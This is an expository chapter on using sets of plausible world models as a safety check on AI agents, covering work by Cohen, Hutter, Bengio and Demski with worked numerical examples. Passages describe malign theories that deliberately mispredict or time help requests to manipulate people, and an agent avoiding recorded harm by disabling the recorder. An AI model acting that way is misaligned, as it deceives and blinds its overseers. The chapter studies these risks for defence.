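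Those shared errors show why agreement among a few trained networks does not guarantee coverage. As with any inner approximation, their agreement does not prove that all members of a confidence set agree. It is still useful for deciding which cases a doctor should review.

### Active learning

If labels are hard to get, a learner can avoid needing most of them by requesting labels only for examples on which the members disagree. With clean labels and 1,000 papaya cut-offs, it requests the label of a fruit in the middle of the remaining range, and each label rules out half of the remaining cut-offs. Ten labels are enough to find the true cut-off, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With random examples, the learner needed about 74 labels for 95% confidence that every remaining cut-off had a risk of at most 5%.

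Noise makes the search longer, but it can still be efficient. If each taster is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the learner can ask seven tasters about each fruit and accept the majority answer. The majority is wrong about 0.3% of the time, so the learner can find the true cut-off with 70 labels and a failure probability below 3%. However, repeating the question does not help if all the tasters make the same mistake.

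The savings also depend on the class. There are none in the earlier example where each function equals 1 at a different input and 0 at all the others, because the learner may have to query nearly every input.

Active learning can also hide a wrong hypothesis class. When labels are clean, any answer about a fruit on which the set's members disagree will match at least one of them, so querying only such fruit never empties the set. If taste also depends on colour, the learner may settle on a single cut-off with no sign that the class is wrong. Only a label that contradicts every member can reveal the error, so the learner should also check some fruit on which all the members agree.

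## Sets of plausible world models as a safety check on AI agents

A learner that answers only when all retained hypotheses agree could also act only when they all agree that the action is safe. Several AI safety researchers propose this check for AI agents, systems that act on their own by sending messages, running programs or controlling machines. Each hypothesis is a theory of the world that gives the probability of each observation that may follow an action. The check keeps every theory that remains plausible given the data. It blocks an action, or refers it to a human, if any of these theories assigns too high a probability to harm.

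*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee of wise people. One member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows who. A majority vote can overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than that member's correct estimate.

Suppose an agent that manages a papaya farm wants to spray a new pesticide mixture. Three theories each predict the chance that the mixture poisons the workers.

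| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is about 1.2%. If the limit is 5%, a check based on this average allows the spraying, while a check based on the highest prediction blocks it. Blocking it protects the workers if C is true but deprives the farm of a useful pesticide if A is true.

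### Avoiding what has never happened

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent of this kind. A mentor, either a human or a program known to be safe, can choose actions for the agent. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Rank the world models by posterior probability and take them from the top until they hold more than a share β of the total, for example 95%.
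2. Find the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward under these models.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor from their posteriors, and compute the reward the mentor would expect to earn.
4. Let the mentor choose if that reward exceeds the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero.

The main safety result needs no list of bad outcomes. Take any event E that has never happened, such as a chemical leak. Among the agent's world models is one that matches the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the data cannot separate them. If β is high enough, the false model probably stays in the set, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. With w_E for the prior probability of the false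 model, the chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w_E.

The theorem requires the class to contain the true model, and E must be simple enough for a program in the class to detect.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the true model has a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and adding E takes another 10 bits of description, w_E is 2⁻³⁰. To keep the failure probability below 1%, the agent must consider models covering all but about 10⁻¹¹ of the posterior. The argument also applies to harmless and useful events, so an agent this pessimistic is reluctant to do anything with a short description until the mentor has done it.

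Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, but the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The theorems do not establish how long this takes. In a forum post about the paper, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that he was unsure how useful a very pessimistic one would be. There is also no practical algorithm for a rich class of world models.

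### Asking for help when theories disagree

An agent that imitates a person needs to model only that person, not the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that keeps a set of plausible models of a human demonstrator. The agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The probability that the agent takes a given action is the lowest that any retained model assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, the agent asks the demonstrator.

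| Model of the driver | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 90% |

If only A and B are in the set, the agent brakes with probability 60%, steers with 30% and asks with 10%. If C is also in the set, the probability of braking falls to 10% and that of asking rises to 60%, while steering stays at 30%.

If the true model has prior probability w, it stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the probability that the agent takes an action on its own is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. Asking the demonstrator adds at most that same probability again, so the total chance of any action at a given step is at most twice the demonstrator's.

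Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator sent four yes-or-no preferences to a restaurant team, and each client quit if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. There were 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked the demonstrator for help an average of about 487 times, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

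The proven limits are much weaker than this result. The theorem on questions bounds the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. With equal priors, the bound for the travel agency is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it does not rule out asking at every step.

Another theorem covers disasters over a whole run. If an event would be rare enough under the demonstrator, it is also rare under the agent, but "rare enough" can be very strict. With two actions, a prior of ½ for the true model and α = 0.005, the theorem's bound for a single step falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is under about 10⁻⁴²⁸. The doubling argument gives a useful bound for any one-step event with a probability below ½, although the factor in that bound can double with each further step.

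### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues apply the same sets directly to harm. They represent harm as a variable that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and each theory assigns a probability of harm to a proposed action. They prove one bound for independent observations and another for observations that may depend on earlier ones.

If observations are independent, the class of theories is countable and includes the true theory with a nonzero prior, and no two theories predict the same distribution, then the true theory's posterior probability tends to 1. The safety check uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Under these assumptions, after some finite number of observations, that theory's predicted probability of harm is never below the true probability.

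In the pesticide example, theory C has the highest product, so the check reports 90%. If C's posterior were only 0.05%, B would have the highest product, and the check would report 2% even if C were true. The theorem guarantees that such errors eventually stop, but it doesn't bound how long that takes.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the ranking rule of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ

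true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the set

at every step and for every possible action. The proof uses the prior-posterior ratio bound, by which the true theory's posterior probability probably never falls below δ times its prior.

With three equal priors and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.0033. Theory C has a posterior of 1%, so it is in the set and the bound is 90%. A cruder bound doesn't require ranking the theories. It divides the highest product by δ times the true theory's prior, which gives 2.7 here. This is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

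### What the guarantee costs

The builder has to choose α without knowing which theory is true or what prior that theory has. Suppose its prior is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and δ = 0.01. The true theory's posterior is then only guaranteed to stay above 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁸. Since posterior probabilities add to 1, about 100 million theories could meet this threshold at once. The ranking rule has the same maximum of 1/α theories. The set is often much smaller, because a few theories may account for most of the posterior probability.

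The threshold cannot be much higher in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory predicts a first observation of 1 with probability δ, a rival predicts it with certainty, and the two make identical predictions afterwards. With probability δ, the first observation is 1 and the true theory's posterior drops to about δ times its prior. It stays there because later observations cannot distinguish the two theories.

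A theory's prior often halves with each extra bit in its description. Suppose the leading theory has almost all of the posterior, and a false variant of it adds an exception such as "this new action causes a disaster". If the exception takes k bits and no observation has tested it, the variant has 2⁻ᵏ times the leading theory's posterior. The table shows which exceptions stay in the set at δ = 0.01.

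| Prior of the true theory | Threshold α | Most theories that fit in the set | Longest untested exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹ | 0.005 | 200 | 7 bits |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | about 100,000 | 16 bits |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | about 100 million | 26 bits |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³³ | about 10³² | 106 bits |

The allowance is always the length of the true theory plus about 6 bits. A realistic theory of the world would be very long, so for almost any untried action, the set could include a theory that predicts disaster. A larger α removes these theories, but it may also remove the true one. The prior-posterior ratio set does not require guessing the true theory's prior, but it can contain infinitely many theories.

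Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest starting with a period in which the demonstrator chooses every action, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the true model's probability has risen to ½ by then, α can be 0.005. But the builder still has to estimate that probability. The method also works poorly if each false model differs from the truth at only one step, because each observation then rules out only a small share of the false models.

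### The exploding bandit

To test their checks, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses one of ten actions at each step, for up to 25 steps. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine the average rewards, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Over 10,000 episodes, they compared the cautious checks with one that used the average prediction and another that knew the true theory.

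With α near zero, the check based on the ranking rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the average, though sometimes with both less reward and more explosions than the average. With equal priors, the proof requires α below 10⁻⁵ for 99% confidence. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that an agent remains useful when the set is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

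In another test, the researchers counted how often the highest prediction in the set was at least the true probability of harm. When α was large, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. However, the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, and for actions with a 50% chance of harm, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Even the check that knew the true theory had a high rate of explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five actions that each have a 10% chance of harm cause at least one explosion with probability 93%. To keep the total risk of those 25 actions below 5%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.2%.

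### The exchange between Demski and Cohen

Both experiments put the true theory in the class. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski (2021) doubted that a realistic class would contain it, and he debated the imitation method with Cohen in the comments. He worried about malign theories, which predict well for a long time and then give a deliberately wrong prediction to serve some goal. The method is safe from them as long as at least one accurate, benign theory remains in the set and can make a different prediction. Demski argued that the benign theories might drop out early, because the world is too complex for any realistic theory to have all the answers.

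His example is a system that imitates a woman called Sally. A benign theory, Ted, happens to be accurate about her views on flowers, while a malign one, Jerry, is accurate about her views on butter. If butter becomes important to Sally, Ted makes worse predictions and may drop out of the set. If only malign theories remain, they can all predict the same harmful action.

Cohen replied that the bound holds for all time, so the risk of dropping the true model from the set does not build up with each new topic. He also expected the class to contain benign and malign versions of each theory, including a benign one that includes knowledge about butter. Safety then depends on whether malign versions have much higher posterior probabilities than benign ones.

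Cohen is right about the theorem, but it applies only if some theory in the class is true. If Ted assigns each observation about butter half the probability that Jerry does, 27 observations reduce Ted's weight to less than 10⁻⁸ of Jerry's. Such a run would be extremely unlikely if Ted were the true theory, but the theorem doesn't make it unlikely if both theories are false. Demski added that without a true theory, the ranking can keep changing forever, much as with the two wrong hypotheses about the nearly fair coin.

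Cohen answered that a real run is finite, so the theory that is best at the end cannot have had a vanishingly small weight earlier, because it would have been unlikely to recover in time. A small enough α would therefore have kept it. This is plausible, but the builder still would not know in advance how small α has to be. Cohen also acknowledged that he had no method that would reliably include the benign theories among those it generates.

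Demski also objected that a malign theory can influence when the system asks for help, and could use the timing to send signals or manipulate people. Cohen thought this channel was very narrow, because a theory that errs deliberately to trigger a question is dropped from the set.

That reply works only for large errors. Suppose the true probabilities of two actions are 60% and 40%, and a malign theory gives 50% to each. The system then asks with probability 10%, and the malign theory's weight takes about 900 answers, on average, to fall to 10⁻⁸ of the true theory's. A malign theory that keeps its errors small could therefore influence many requests, though this doesn't show that it could cause harm that way.

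Demski and Cohen disagreed about how much computation the method would need. Demski expected it to need perhaps a hundred separately trained networks, which would make it a hundred times slower. Cohen replied that any search for the best theory has to consider many others, so the system only has to keep the runners-up. But gradient training adjusts one network at a time, and earlier versions of that network are usually too similar to provide independent predictions. Demski expected even separately trained networks to share many flaws.

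### Theories that differ only on harm

Even if a class of theories includes a true one, it may also include others that match the true theory on all past data but differ from it on harm. Demski's malign theories are one example, but such differences can also come from how people record harm.

Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means "harm has occurred" with one in which it means "someone has recorded harm". As long as the records are correct, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors does not change. If the recording system fails, the data favour the second theory, because the data consist of records. An agent that relied on the second theory alone could avoid "harm" by disabling the recorder.

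With a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the set until the recorder first fails. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. The check has to block that attempt, because successful tampering produces false data that may remove the correct theory from the set.

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a forum post, applies the same reasoning to a camera that guards a diamond. One model reports whether the diamond is there, and another reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both fit the human labels on past videos, but a clever thief could cause the second model to miss a theft that the first would report. The system therefore raises the alarm if either model reports a theft.

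The post also suggests a way to search for such models without listing them. An adversary trains a world model to make the agent's rewards as low as possible while fitting the data almost as well as the best model. The agent then trains inside this model. If every lie in the data led to punishment, the adversary can choose a model that also punishes lies no human would notice.

The same freedom allows absurd theories, such as the post's example that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The post suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, or adding data showing that certain actions are harmless. It also argues that doing too little is a graceful way for an agent to fail. That is true only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for a car on a motorway.

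Someone also has to define harm. In his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio advises against training on human-labelled examples of harm because a system could easily overfit them. He suggests describing harm in ordinary language, perhaps with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and having the AI consider every plausible interpretation.

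But observations may never distinguish one interpretation from another. The bound for independent data then does not apply, because it requires theories that predict different distributions. Suppose two interpretations fit equally well, with posteriors that stay at 80% and 20%. The first gives an action a 10% chance of harm and the second gives it 35%. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.08 and 0.07, so the check returns 10% no matter how much data arrives, even if the second interpretation is correct. The ranking rule can keep both interpretations, but it also keeps every overcautious one with a similar prior.

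### From listed theories to trained networks

The tests with 1,024 and 531,441 theories could use exact posteriors, but nobody can list all plausible theories of the real world. In his essay, Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate the posterior and to search for plausible theories that predict harm. He argues that slightly wrong probabilities can be corrected with a margin, and that extra false theories mainly make the system too cautious. The serious error is giving almost no probability to a plausible theory, because sampling from the network will not reveal that theory.

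To reduce this danger, he suggests making the network consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that humans have also missed. Bengio and colleagues note that the ranked set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They also warn that an agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a broader design, Scientist AI, that separates predicting the world from acting in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for the design's central part, the Predictor, a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The Predictor's training data distinguish "someone claimed that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", so that the network treats human claims as evidence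 instead of learning to repeat them. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

The Predictor also checks actions by comparing the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1% without the action and 1% with it, the action raises the odds about tenfold. The system abstains if the increase exceeds a limit.

The paper's main theorem is about what training produces. It calls a Predictor dangerous if its use, even behind this check, would raise the odds of a particular harm above a limit. Then, at every stage of training,

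probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training favours them. These arguments are plausible, but they are not based on measurements of a trained system. The paper also specifies what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve, but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it.

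This addresses the errors of a trained network, an open problem in the 2024 work, which assumed exact posteriors. The new theorem measures safety by what the posterior predicts and does not guarantee coverage of the true theory. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. It also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

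The check now uses one estimate of the posterior probability instead of the highest prediction among plausible theories. This avoids blocking an action because of a single far-fetched theory, but loses the worst-case protection. In the pesticide example, a perfect Predictor would report a 1.2% chance of harm, and a system with a 5% limit would approve the spraying even if theory C were true.
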